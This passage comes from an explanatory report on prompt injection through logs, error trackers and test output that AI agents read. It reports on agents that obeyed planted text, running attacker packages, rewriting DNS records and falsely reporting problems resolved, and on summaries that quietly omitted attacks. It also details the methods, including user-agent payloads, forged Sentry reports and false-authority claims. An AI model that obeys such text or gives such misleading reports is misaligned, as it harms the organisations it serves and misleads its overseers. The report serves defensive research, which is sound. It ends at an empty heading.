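They tried four kinds of planted text: blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions, false claims to speak for the security team, imitations of the log's own structure or of an analyst's verdict, and orders made to look like encoded data. With three tasks and four levels of defence, that made 48 conditions. The table gives the attacker's success rate with no defence, followed by the rate under the defence with the lowest average:

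| Planted text | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% | 9%, then 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68%, then 33% | 49%, then 24% | 34%, then 20% |
| Imitation of trusted text | 17%, then 16% | 96%, then 38% | 39%, then 10% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

Blunt orders never changed a classification, with or without a defence. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers train models specifically to resist such orders. But a false claim of authority made the undefended model label 82 of 120 attacks benign. They argue that the model detected the attack in those entries but gave the supposed colleague's opinion more weight than the evidence.

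The bottom row works as a rough control. The model recognised the attack in all 1,440 entries containing instructions made to look encoded, so its failures with the other kinds of text came from the text rather than from a general difficulty in reading these logs.

### Why summaries were easiest to corrupt

A log summary can mislead without containing any false statement, whereas a model that misclassifies an attack has to put a plainly wrong label on something in its input. When summarising, the model decides which details matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can influence each of those decisions.

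The undefended model's 96% shows how much of this happened by omission. Pandey and Bhujang separately counted outputs that explicitly labelled the attack benign, and for these summaries the count was zero. In nearly all of them the model had left out the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act. A company that monitored its summaries for wrong labels would have missed almost every failure. (The one corrupted summary that they print does say that the entry had been classified as benign, which is hard to square with a count of zero unless it came from another condition.)

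Part of the gap between the tasks comes from the scoring. A summary could fail in several ways and a classification in only one, so summaries would probably have scored worse even if the planted text had influenced the model equally in both tasks. Still, an omission can be as harmful as a wrong label to an analyst who reads only the summary.

Each summary in the tests also covered a single entry, whereas in practice a model usually condenses many records, and the planted text is only part of its input.

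### Why restricting the answer did not always help

Pandey and Bhujang's first defence marked each field with tags and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a neutral marker, which is similar to masking but cruder. The third kept the tags and the warning but, instead of filtering, forced the model to answer in a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences. The attacker's average success rate was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% with the first, 13.2% with the second and 11.8% with the third.

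These averages include two kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would presumably avoid. For only false authority and imitated text, the average falls from about 51% with no defence to about 33% with tags and a warning, 23% with the filter and 24% with fixed answers. So the apparent advantage of fixed answers over the filter comes almost entirely from blunt orders, which rarely worked even without a defence.

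In one case the restriction seems to have made the classifier easier to fool. With tags and a warning, false claims of authority fooled it 15% of the time. When Pandey and Bhujang also restricted its answers, the rate rose to 33%, and their margins of error of 7 to 9 points are too small to explain the difference. They reason that the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the claim, so it cannot stop the claim from influencing the verdict, and that a narrow choice of answers pushes doubtful cases towards benign. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because a model limited to a one-word label cannot mention that an entry contains an odd claim.

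Fixed answers did help with summaries, halving the success rate of imitated text from 75% with tags and a warning to 38%. This was probably because the model could no longer hide an attack in a paragraph of reassuring prose, though it could still pick the reassuring sentence from the list. None of the defences combined the filter with fixed answers, which would have been the natural next test. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign verdict and having a person review any decision not to escalate.

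### LogInject and how its percentages fit together

Karanjai and colleagues built a larger benchmark called LogInject. It has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569, or one in five, contain planted text. They used it to test three models in commercial use. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Before the researchers added defences, the attacks succeeded an average of 83.4% of the time across the models, with a maximum of 88.2%. A variant designed to get past simple filters succeeded 76.4% of the time.

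They then combined three defences: filtering the logs, strengthening the model's instructions and checking its output. They report a 90.4% reduction in attacks and a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

The 90.4% reduction and the final rate of 8.4% fit the maximum starting rate of 88.2%, within rounding, but not the average of 83.4%. A 90.4% reduction would leave about 8.5% from the maximum and 8.0% from the average. The reduction therefore probably describes the most vulnerable case, and the average over all three models may have ended up a little lower or higher than 8.4%. With either starting rate, roughly one planted text in twelve still worked against all three defences together.

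The average of 83.4% is about three times the 26.6% that Pandey and Bhujang measured without defences. However, their average gives kinds of text that failed the same weight as kinds that worked, and the two studies used different models, aims and definitions of success. Pandey and Bhujang's results ranged from 0% to 96% on a single model, and the rate in Shah's experiments with agents ranged from 0% to 86.2% depending on the model, so a single average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular product.

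### When a search step chooses what the model reads

A company's logs are usually too long for a model to read in full. Many summarising tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks the records that seem most relevant to the analyst's question and passes only those to the model. Planted text can influence the summary only if the search retrieves it.

A smaller test, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, measured both steps. Its researchers put planted text in the user-agent field of web requests and asked five small open models to summarise suspicious activity. The text tried to make the model name an address belonging to the attacker as the place to report the incident. The researchers varied the number of log entries and the form of the planted text, and ran each model 50 times in each of nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 of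 2,250 runs, or 16.1%:

| Entries in the log | One planted entry | One planted entry resembling a relevant security event | Several planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0%, although retrieved | 0%, never retrieved | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0%, never retrieved | 0%, although retrieved | 1.2% |

Two of the zeros occurred because the search step never retrieved the text, so they are not evidence that the models can resist the attack. An evaluator who recorded only the final summaries would have wrongly concluded that the models had resisted it. In two other conditions, the text reached the model in every run and still had no effect, so retrieval was necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

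The models were much easier to fool when the log had only ten entries, probably because there was little other text to compete with the planted text. A longer log is not dependable protection, because analysts narrow their searches to a few suspicious events, and small organisations and quiet nights produce short logs. A search step also looks for records that resemble the question, and an attacker can try to write text that does. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, an experiment with emails and other documents, several defences failed to stop malicious text from being retrieved.

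The number of runs makes this study look more precise than it is. In the conditions for which the researchers report retrieval rates, the search found the planted text either every time or never. This suggests that each condition used one fixed set of logs, in which case its 250 runs repeated a single search. The results are also erratic. The search found a single planted entry among 50 records but not among 100, and the entry resembling a security event among 100 but not among 50. With other logs, the search could easily have missed the planted text in different conditions.

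Attacks succeeded most often against Qwen 2.5 7B, in 26.4% of its runs, and least often against Phi-3 Mini, in 2.4%. The Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model on this basis, because a weak model may fail to follow planted text for the same reason that it fails to follow parts of the analyst's request. The tests included no defence, so they do not show how much a warning in the model's instructions would have helped.

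### A customer's note in a software test failure

Test output also contains outsiders' text if the test runs against data that customers entered. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, built a small demonstration around Cypress, a tool that tests websites by operating them in a browser. One test checked that an orders page shortened long delivery notes. When it failed, Cypress printed the text it had found on the page, including a customer's whole note. The note began with a delivery instruction, followed by text addressed to the AI agent that would read the failure. This text included requests to leave the failure out of the agent's summary and to send data to an outside address.

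Between 8 and 29 November 2026, three open models read output from 55 test runs that contained a planted note. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 attempts to summarise the output, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. Those two still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A model that quotes planted text without obeying it passes the text on to the next reader, and if that reader is another agent, it may obey it.

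No attempt got past the limits around the agent. The agent had no passwords for the test service, the chat system or the servers. It could read the test run only through a restricted interface, and it could post one message through a separate program. Mikhalev decided against filtering the failure messages, because a filter strict enough to remove instructions would also remove details the agent needed.

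Mikhalev's test was small, with one note, one kind of fault and a system built for the purpose. It clearly shows that a company can contain an agent by restricting its tools, even if the agent follows planted text almost every time. But these restrictions do not make the agent's summaries accurate. Mikhalev points out that a summary that omits the failed test could make a blocked software release look ready to everyone who reads the chat, so a company also needs a separate program to report which tests failed.

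### Warnings work better against orders than against false evidence

Telling a model to treat logs as untrusted data is the simplest defence, and in one experiment it stopped nearly all the attacks. Kim, Kim and Min (2026), in *Evidence-Borne Prompt Injection in LLM-Assisted Textual Evidence Triage*, had GPT-4o classify 300 synthetic messages from a criminal investigation as normal or suspicious, along with 9,000 versions of them that contained planted instructions. The model was almost perfectly accurate on the originals, but it gave the attacker's preferred answer for 31.3% of the altered versions. A warning in its instructions cut this to 0.6% without reducing its accuracy on the originals.

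Planted text made a normal message look suspicious in 54.1% of cases but made a suspicious one look normal in only 8.5%. A model may well lean towards caution when a message mentions danger, even in planted text. If the same is true of security logs, an outsider would find it easier to flood staff with false alarms than to hide an intrusion, although Pandey and Bhujang's 68% shows that hiding one can also work.

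Pandey and Bhujang's warning was less effective. Adding it along with tags cut the success rate of false authority claims against the classifier from 68% to 15%, but the rate for text that imitated the record stayed at 17%. A model can recognise a claim to speak for the security team as an attempt to influence it, but text that passes for part of the record is harder to discount because the model was told to rely on the record.

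Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, explain that detectors have the same difficulty because most of them look for an instruction, and a false statement doesn't contain one. Rules that match known patterns can miss even explicit instructions. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), such a filter stopped only 3 of 20. But false statements are not always persuasive. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it.

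### A test on a current model

Of these experiments, the one in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used the models closest to those that companies can use now. Canale simulated a 200-person company, with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own, and had two Google models decide which security alerts to close. The models were Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Their instructions already told them to treat every field as untrusted data.

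Both models dismissed real attacks even without planted text. In one two-day simulation, conventional software detected 39 attacks and passed its alerts to the models. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of those attacks, and flash-lite did so for 17. They also removed about nine in ten false alarms, which is why a company would use them. Researchers studying planted text have to subtract this error rate, or they will attribute mistakes to the attacker that the model would have made anyway.

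Canale compared each case with and without the planted text. Fixed texts that resembled instructions almost never caused a model to close a case. Gemini 4 closed none because of them and sometimes became more suspicious, while flash-lite closed one and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed.

Plausible false explanations of the activity did better. Canale had a second model write them and try again after seeing each verdict. Against flash-lite, this attacker hid 15 of 27 attacks within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it hid 4 of 24, all at the first attempt, and three further attempts hid no more. Gemini 4 does not always give the same verdict on the same evidence, so chance may account for some of the four. More than 80% of attempts backfired, leading the model to call the activity malicious. Real outsiders would rarely learn the verdict, so the results for repeated attempts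 overstate what they could do.

A fixed rule outside the model cut the attacker's successes further, to 8 of 27 against flash-lite and 2 of 24 against Gemini 4. The rule let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below a set level. In Canale's complete system, which sent the riskiest alerts straight to people, the same kind of attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. In three newly generated simulations without text planted to mislead the model, Gemini 4 still missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on its verdict.

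### What synthetic logs and older models can show

Synthetic logs are well suited to comparisons because the experimenter who generates them knows which records describe attacks, and can change the task, the defence or the planted text while keeping everything else the same. This is how experiments showed that gpt-4o-mini was easier to mislead when summarising than when classifying, and how Canale compared instructions with explanations.

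These experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often an attack would work on a commercial product. They leave out the processing done by real logging systems, which shorten long fields, change their format and add details. Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that this could help or hinder the attacker. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's conference poster from the software company Salesforce, describes work to trace which outsider-controlled fields survive in a real company's log store and reach the agents that read it. Attacks are also unrealistically frequent in the experiments. Six in ten of Pandey and Bhujang's log entries recorded attacks, and Canale's imaginary company suffered about 49 a day. Real attacks are much rarer, so analysts may get used to accepting the model's verdict that nothing is wrong.

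Results from older models can mislead in either direction. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program that simulated a model's behaviour based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed in 92% of classifications without defences, but the real success rate was zero. A company that relied on the earlier research would have defended itself mainly against an attack that no longer worked. Similarly, the 68% and 96% from gpt-4o-mini are weak evidence about Gemini 4, and Gemini 4's good results against fixed texts are weak evidence about a small open model that a company runs to save money or keep its logs private.

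The experiments also measure only the model's output, not how people respond to it. Breitinger and colleagues count a wrong conclusion as a success for the attacker unless the model gives a warning specific enough to direct the investigator to the error, reasoning that people check automated results less carefully than their own work. They did not test this assumption on investigators. An analyst might notice that a summary leaves out an alert if they have seen the original, but could miss the omission when handling hundreds of summaries in a shift.

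## Demonstrations on commercial products and reports of real attacks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the agent, wrote the logs or did both. Three companies have also tested planted text on products that customers were already using: Google's log assistant, a popular open-source assistant, and coding agents connected to monitoring and security services. Their findings show what happens when working products pass strangers' text to one another, but are weaker evidence of how often an attack succeeds. All three companies sell security products or services.

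### A phishing link in Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant in Google's cloud console, can explain log entries to customers. In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google that an outsider could influence those explanations. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how its researchers set up a mock victim's small web service in Google's cloud, then sent it a request with planted text in the user agent. Google's logging service recorded the user agent as usual. When the researchers, acting as the customer, asked Gemini about the log, its summary contained the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

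The customer did not have to select the affected entry, because a general question, such as why an application was failing for some users, could make Gemini search the logs and find it. The console also hid most of the text Gemini had received unless the customer expanded it. Someone reading the summary saw a link in an answer from Google's own assistant instead of the very strange browser name in the original entry.

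In this test, the attacker only got a link into Gemini's answer, and the customer still had to click it and enter a password. Gemini also had permission to look up the customer's cloud resources. Tenable wrote that it "should be possible" for an attacker to make Gemini put what it found into a link, but did not demonstrate this. Tenable's formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), also mentions unauthorised actions and elevated access, but its overall rating of medium better matches what the test showed.

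Tenable listed ten types of Google Cloud service whose logs could record a user agent sent by a stranger, and pointed out that an attacker could send the same text to many customers without knowing which of them used Gemini.

Google confirmed the finding in January 2025, paid Tenable a reward in February and reported a fix on 5 March. Gemini's log summaries no longer contain clickable links and instead show the address in plain text beside the link text, so a customer can at least see where it leads. According to Tenable, Google had already restricted links in Gemini's answers elsewhere, so the log feature seems to have been an overlooked exception.

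Google's fix is similar to the one the developers of most terminals made when they turned off title reporting. It removed something the display could do with the text, so Google did not have to judge whether any particular text was hostile. But an attacker can still try to make the summary leave out an intrusion or explain it away, because that does not require a link.

### OpenClaw reads its own logs and refuses

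OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read its user's messages, run commands and act in the user's online accounts. The research behind Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (February 2026) began when staff at the European security company made mistakes while setting up OpenClaw on a spare computer. They asked the assistant what was wrong, and it worked out the answer by reading its own logs. When the staff read the same logs, they found thousands of warnings, some of which quoted user agents.

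OpenClaw wrote these warnings when a connection closed early. Without cleaning or shortening them, it copied in the user agent and the origin, a field naming the website that a request supposedly came from. This let an outsider put almost 14,800 characters, several pages of text, into the log. The outsider needed no account but had to be able to reach the installation over the internet. Eye Security cites a scan that found more than 10,000 reachable installations, though a scan cannot show how many of their owners ask the assistant to read its logs.

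Eye Security then planted a long set of instructions and asked its own OpenClaw agent to investigate a problem. The agent read the text, warned that it might be a prompt injection and did not follow the instructions. The company could not reliably get the agent to obey, so it described the flaw as a risk that depends on how people use the logs.

Here an agent recognised a real attack, which no terminal can do. But this was a single agent, running a model that Eye Security does not name, and the planted text was mostly a new set of instructions, the kind Pasquini and colleagues found agents usually recognise. An agent with access to someone's email, cloud accounts and command line can also do a lot of damage in the rare case where it fails to recognise an attack.

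The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, and GitLab lists it in its security advisory database. Eye Security had suggested removing or cleaning the two fields, limiting their length, and designing agents not to read raw logs that contain outsiders' text. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* quotes the maintainers' advisory, which says that "impact is limited" for users who don't feed logs into a language model. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenClaw runs on a language model and reads its own logs whenever a user asks for help with it.

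### Agentjacking: forged error reports in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from its customers' websites and apps. When a page fails in a visitor's browser, the browser sends Sentry a report using a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which anyone can copy from the website's code. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to publish because its holder can send reports but not read them. A stranger can therefore report an error that never happened and choose almost all of the report's contents.

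On 9 June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, described an attack on coding agents in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*. Developers can connect agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to Sentry through an MCP server, a program that fetches Sentry's records for the agent. The researchers sent Sentry a forged error report that appeared to include Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent received the forged report along with the genuine ones and followed the forged advice to download and run a software package.

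The package was Tenet's own. According to *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, the package checked whether the computer held credentials for cloud services and code repositories, then reported back to Tenet's server. It ran with the developer's permissions, so a criminal's package could have taken the credentials themselves. The sender of the report had permission only to tell Sentry about errors, but the agent acted on the report with the developer's permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

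An outsider can write much more of a Sentry report than of a web server's log, because the sender supplies almost all of the report. It can therefore resemble the complete incident reports in Shah's *LogJack* experiment. Success rates from Sentry are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by putting text in the username of a login attempt.

Tenet described the attack as "invisible to every security control", but its explanation covers only firewalls and malware detectors, which look for unauthorised behaviour. They did not detect the attack because the developer had authorised the agent, and the agent had permission to use Sentry and run commands. A prompt asking the developer to approve each command is also a security control. Tenet wrote that the attack required nothing beyond the developer's normal workflow, but for many developers that workflow includes approving commands.

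Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, and reported that they ran the code anyway. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent that finds what looks like a real problem works out a repair and regards it as the result of its own investigation. A warning about outside data therefore never seems to apply, he said. This explanation fits the behaviour of Pasquini and colleagues' agents, which added their own accurate details to the attacker's diagnosis. It is harder to reconcile with *LogJack*, in which some models almost never ran the planted command.

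Tenet had told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry acknowledged it the same day. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem and instead added a filter for one specific piece of text that Tenet had used. The filter blocks copies of Tenet's test, but attacks that use other text can still get through the same way. Tenet released a free tool, Agent-JackStop, that changes the settings of Claude Code and Cursor to make such attacks harder.

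### What the 2,388 organisations and the 85% measure

Tenet found working public keys for 2,388 organisations, which it called exposed. Websites that use Sentry normally publish this key, so the figure is mostly a count of the Sentry customers Tenet could identify. The count does not measure how many of them had connected an agent to Sentry, or how many allowed the agent to run commands. The yage.ai post adds that 71 of the organisations, or about 3%, appear in a ranking of the million most popular websites, so most were probably small.

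The 85% success rate is harder to interpret because reports of it differ. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet achieved it in controlled tests against more than 100 organisations, using several of the most popular coding agents. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's code. Both could be true if Tenet tested about 120 organisations and agents at slightly more than 100 of them ran the code.

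Accounts also differ on whether these organisations had agreed to take part. Pinggy, a company that makes networking tools for developers, calls them consenting, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* calls them real-world targets:

| Account | What "more than 100" refers to | How it describes the test or the organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Tenet Security | Agents that acted on forged errors | "Controlled testing", with execution confirmed at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers |
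| The Hacker News | Organisations tested | Tested "in a controlled manner" |
| *Agentjacking* | Copies of coding agents tested | "Victims", including a company worth about $250 billion |
| Hackread | Organisations whose agents ran the code | Global organisations that ran "controlled validation code" |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Targets on which Tenet confirmed the attack | "Real-world targets" |
| Pinggy | Organisations tested | "Consenting" |

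One argument for Pinggy's version is that Tenet needed to know how many agents had read the text to calculate a success rate, and participants who had agreed to help could have told it. Someone who sends a forged error to a stranger's Sentry account learns nothing unless an agent runs the code and the code reports back. If nothing comes back, the agent may have refused, or no agent may have opened the report.

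Tenet could also have measured the rate on its own machines and counted the organisations separately. Hackread mentions "tested environments" on Windows, macOS and automated cloud systems, which sounds like a laboratory. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet said its "campaign" used disclosure headers and collected limited metadata, not secrets. The headers presumably identified the traffic as security research, and Tenet would have had little reason to include them if every recipient already knew about the test.

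"Controlled" most likely meant that Tenet controlled the package and limited what it collected. It is not good evidence that the organisations had given permission, and Pinggy's single word does not establish that they had. If they had not, the test raises an ethical problem, because it involved running code on other people's computers. It would also be stronger evidence of real danger than a laboratory test, because the agents would have been working for real developers, under those developers' usual settings and approval steps.

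Sources also disagree about what the 85% measures. Pinggy gives it as the success rate in trials where agents were told to distrust tool output, while most accounts give it as the overall rate. If Pinggy is right, 85% of attacks worked despite the warning, but we can't tell what effect the warning had without the rate for unwarned agents. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* goes further and says that warned agents always ran the instructions. It also says that a single forged report took over all the coding agents at the $250 billion company, whereas Tenet's own summary claims only that agents ran its code at organisations of that size.

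### Ghostjacking: when a firewall records what it blocked

In August 2026 Sternberg and two colleagues, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov, presented a second set of attacks at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They called the attacks Ghostjacking and demonstrated them on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

Cloudflare sells a firewall that blocks suspicious requests to a website and logs them so that the customer's staff can see what happened. SC Media reports that Tenet planted text in the user-agent field of a request that the firewall was bound to block, and made the text look like the output of a security scanner. The firewall blocked the request and logged the text, which then reached an agent that an analyst had asked to review blocked traffic.

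According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the agent rewrote the company's DNS records and reported that the issue was resolved. DNS records determine where a domain's web traffic and email are sent, so whoever controls them can redirect both. The agent used the access the company had given it to manage its Cloudflare account. The outsider had no access and had just had a request refused.

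The firewall and the log both worked correctly. The case resembles the rpc.statd attack, which also succeeded through a logged warning. Rpc.statd's developers could fix their call to the logging function, but Cloudflare's log contained no comparable mistake, and an analyst would want it to include the contents of the blocked request.

ThreatCluster's *GhostJacking* (2026), a summary of news reports, gives a 90% success rate against agents such as Claude Code but does not connect the rate to the Cloudflare demonstration. The figure could mean that an agent handed over a domain in nine trials out of ten, or it could combine several platforms and less serious actions. The summary also says that the attack affects at least half of the Fortune 500. That can only be an estimate of how many of these companies use the products involved, because nobody has shown that planted text influenced agents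 at 250 of them.

Websites report their own errors to Datadog with a public key, as they do with Sentry, and a stranger can use the same key. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet found more than 2,700 of these Datadog keys. Like the count of 2,388 Sentry customers, this figure indicates how many organisations accept reports from strangers, but not how many let an agent act on those reports.

The Sentry demonstration added a second agent, Sentry's own Seer, which analyses errors and suggests repairs. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Seer accepted a planted repair as its own conclusion and passed it to a coding agent, which SC Media identifies as Cursor.

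Here the advice containing the attacker's repair came from Sentry's own product, whereas the forged report in the June attack only looked like Sentry's advice. A coding agent that checked where its instructions came from would have found a legitimate source. The agents in Surapani and colleagues' hypothetical invoice case failed in much the same way, but Seer and Cursor are commercial products. Marking outsiders' text in the original record would have helped Cursor only if Seer had kept the mark in its own analysis.

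Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog, Sentry and Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Desktop.

### Who should repair it?

Tenet reported that Sentry responded to the first disclosure by calling the root problem "technically not defensible". According to the yage.ai post, Sentry had not published its own statement as of mid-June 2026. The likely reason for Sentry's position is that reports about a website come from its visitors' browsers, so the website has to give every visitor the means to send one. Replacing the public key with a secret one would not help, because the website would have to put the secret in its code, where visitors could read it. Sentry therefore has no dependable way to tell a real visitor's crash from an invented one.

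Filtering would not solve this either, because a filter strict enough to remove all planted advice would also remove the genuine advice in error messages. CPO Magazine says Sentry also recommends that customers put a separate program between Sentry and the agent, and VPNCentral describes Sentry's MCP server as meant for use under human supervision.

In the earlier disputes over terminals and spreadsheets, makers of the software that wrote the records could say they did not know which program would open them. Sentry can say the same of its error collection, but not of its MCP server, which it built specifically for agents to read its records. The server could, for example, return Sentry's own guidance separately from text that came from a visitor's browser. A model might still accept the visitor's text, but it would be harder to pass that text off as advice from Sentry. Sentry's own agent,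 Seer, has adopted a planted repair, and in such cases Sentry is responsible for both the agent and the record it read.

Other vendors did make changes, though their problems were narrower. Google controlled both the log store and the assistant, so it could restrict the assistant's output without asking anyone else. OpenClaw's maintainers also controlled both. Sentry's case is harder because Sentry runs the service that stores the report, another company makes the agent, and the developer decides what the agent may do. MCP does not solve this problem. According to the yage.ai post, the protocol's 2025 security improvements dealt with who may connect to a server and did not address whether the content the server returns is trustworthy.

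Tenet argues that "the only place left to catch it is at the agent's runtime", when the agent is about to act. Sentry cannot monitor what an agent does with a report after it leaves Sentry's servers. A firewall can detect a developer's computer downloading a package, but such downloads are routine. Only a tool that monitors the agent can connect the download to the error report that prompted it.

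Tenet has a commercial interest in this conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of Tenet's product on 17 June, eight days after the Agentjacking post. The product simulates an agent's likely next steps and intervenes if they look dangerous. The argument has some support from Shah, who was not selling a product and also reported that checking an agent's commands worked better than scanning the records it reads. But "the only place left" is too strong, because a company can also prevent an agent that reads public error reports from running commands at all, without using a product from Tenet or anyone else.

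Sternberg told TechSpective that distinguishing a legitimate new package from a malicious one requires knowledge of the business that no AI company has. A runtime check on the agent requires the same knowledge. Blocking every unfamiliar package would interrupt ordinary work, but a check that allows packages that seem to match the task may well let through a malicious one presented as a fix.

Sternberg compares the situation with early cloud computing, when the industry took years to agree which security tasks belonged to the provider and which to the customer. Nobody has drawn up an equivalent division for agents. Meanwhile, Sternberg advises companies to list where their agents operate and what data they read, and to start by examining the tools that bring in public data. Only the company using the agent knows all of this, and it can act without waiting for Sentry or Anthropic to accept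 responsibility.

### Have criminals used diagnostic data against agents?

Nutrient's *Emerging threats* is the closest thing to a report of a real attack. It describes a forged issue in the Sentry account of Nutrient, a maker of document software. The sender urged whoever read the issue, whether an engineer or an AI agent, to run a package that posed as a Sentry diagnostic tool. The package printed believable output while trying to collect credentials and details of the development environment. The sender used the public route for error reports and did not break into Nutrient's Sentry account.

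This establishes that a forged report carrying harmful software reached a working company. Nutrient describes an attempt, and the sender is unknown. It could have been a criminal or Tenet, whose test used the same route, a similar disguise and a package that looked for credentials. Nutrient calls the package it found a credential stealer, whereas Tenet said its test collected limited metadata and no secrets. If both descriptions are accurate, the sender was someone other than Tenet. But an engineer who found an unknown program searching for passwords would reasonably call it a credential stealer, even if it only reported which files existed.

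Stronger claims, such as those of real attacks, have less evidence behind them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a security consultancy, reported active exploitation through 21 June 2026 but did not link it to a specific incident. According to Hackread, Tenet's validation period ended on 17 June, so some of the activity that people noticed that month may have been Tenet's. CPO Magazine considered it unclear whether anyone had used Agentjacking in a real attack. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

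In tests, commercial agents have followed text planted in diagnostic data. Agents at real organisations probably also did so when Tenet sent them forged errors. At least one company has received a forged error report that may have come from a criminal. None of these is a confirmed case of a criminal using diagnostic data to make an agent do harm. The counts of public keys measure the opportunity for such attacks, not whether any have happened.

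A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that none had happened. After a successful attack, the victim's records show the developer's agent running a command with the developer's permissions. If stolen passwords turn up later, investigators may blame an infected package and never ask why the agent installed it. To find the cause, they would need a record of what the agent read before it acted, and many companies may not keep one. Successful Log4Shell attacks were hard to count even though far more people were looking for them.

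Failed attempts should be easier to find, because the planted text stays in the error tracker or log store until somebody deletes it, which is why Nutrient could describe its forged issue. A security company could also publish a decoy website with a Sentry key and wait for forged reports. If many decoys received none over several months, that would be fairly good evidence that nobody was sending them indiscriminately, but weak evidence against an attacker who chose a few targets with care. The company would also have to connect an agent to the decoy to learn whether the attempts worked.

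Attackers may also have had little reason to try this attack so far. It works only if the target has connected an agent to the affected records, lets it run commands, and asks it to look at errors before somebody deletes the forged one. Attackers began exploiting Log4Shell on a large scale within days of its disclosure, but they could test for that flaw with a single request and often learned the result at once. Someone who forges an error report may wait weeks for an agent to read it. The delay makes the attack less attractive. It also means that a few months without reported attacks after a disclosure are weaker evidence of low danger than they would be for an ordinary software flaw.

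## Measurements of how well newer models and filters resist planted instructions

Most of the agents that followed planted text in these experiments and demonstrations ran models that their developers have since replaced, so the problem might fade as companies upgrade. The evidence partly supports this. In one test, a single attack worked about one time in six on Anthropic's models from early 2026 and one time in a thousand on a later model. But the success rate also depends heavily on the test. Published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 range from 0% to 90%.

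### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's request, and text in a tool's output ranks lowest. In training, developers give the model many examples in which these conflict, such as a web page containing an instruction to disregard the user, and reward it for following the higher-ranked instruction.

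Companies usually combine this training with a filter, or guardrail, often a smaller language model that screens the main model's input and output. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft strengthens the model's instructions, marks untrusted text, and adds a filter called Prompt Shields.

In Anthropic's own tests, such safeguards greatly reduced successful attacks in one case and modestly in another. The company publishes its results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 operated a web browser, 31.5% of attempted attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. When the older Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.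 The safeguards may have improved in the months between the two cards. The Opus 4.8 figures are also rates per attempt, whereas an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed.

Filters have done much worse on diagnostic data, as when they missed nearly every planted record in Shah's *LogJack* experiment.

A filter can also change which model handles a task. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 handed some tasks to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack was against the fallback model. Those tests may have included attacks other than planted text. Still, a company that chooses Fable for its resistance may sometimes rely on a weaker model without noticing. This could easily happen with security logs, because the safeguards look for cybersecurity work and, as paddo notes,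 sometimes react to tasks that involve none.

### Results for recent models

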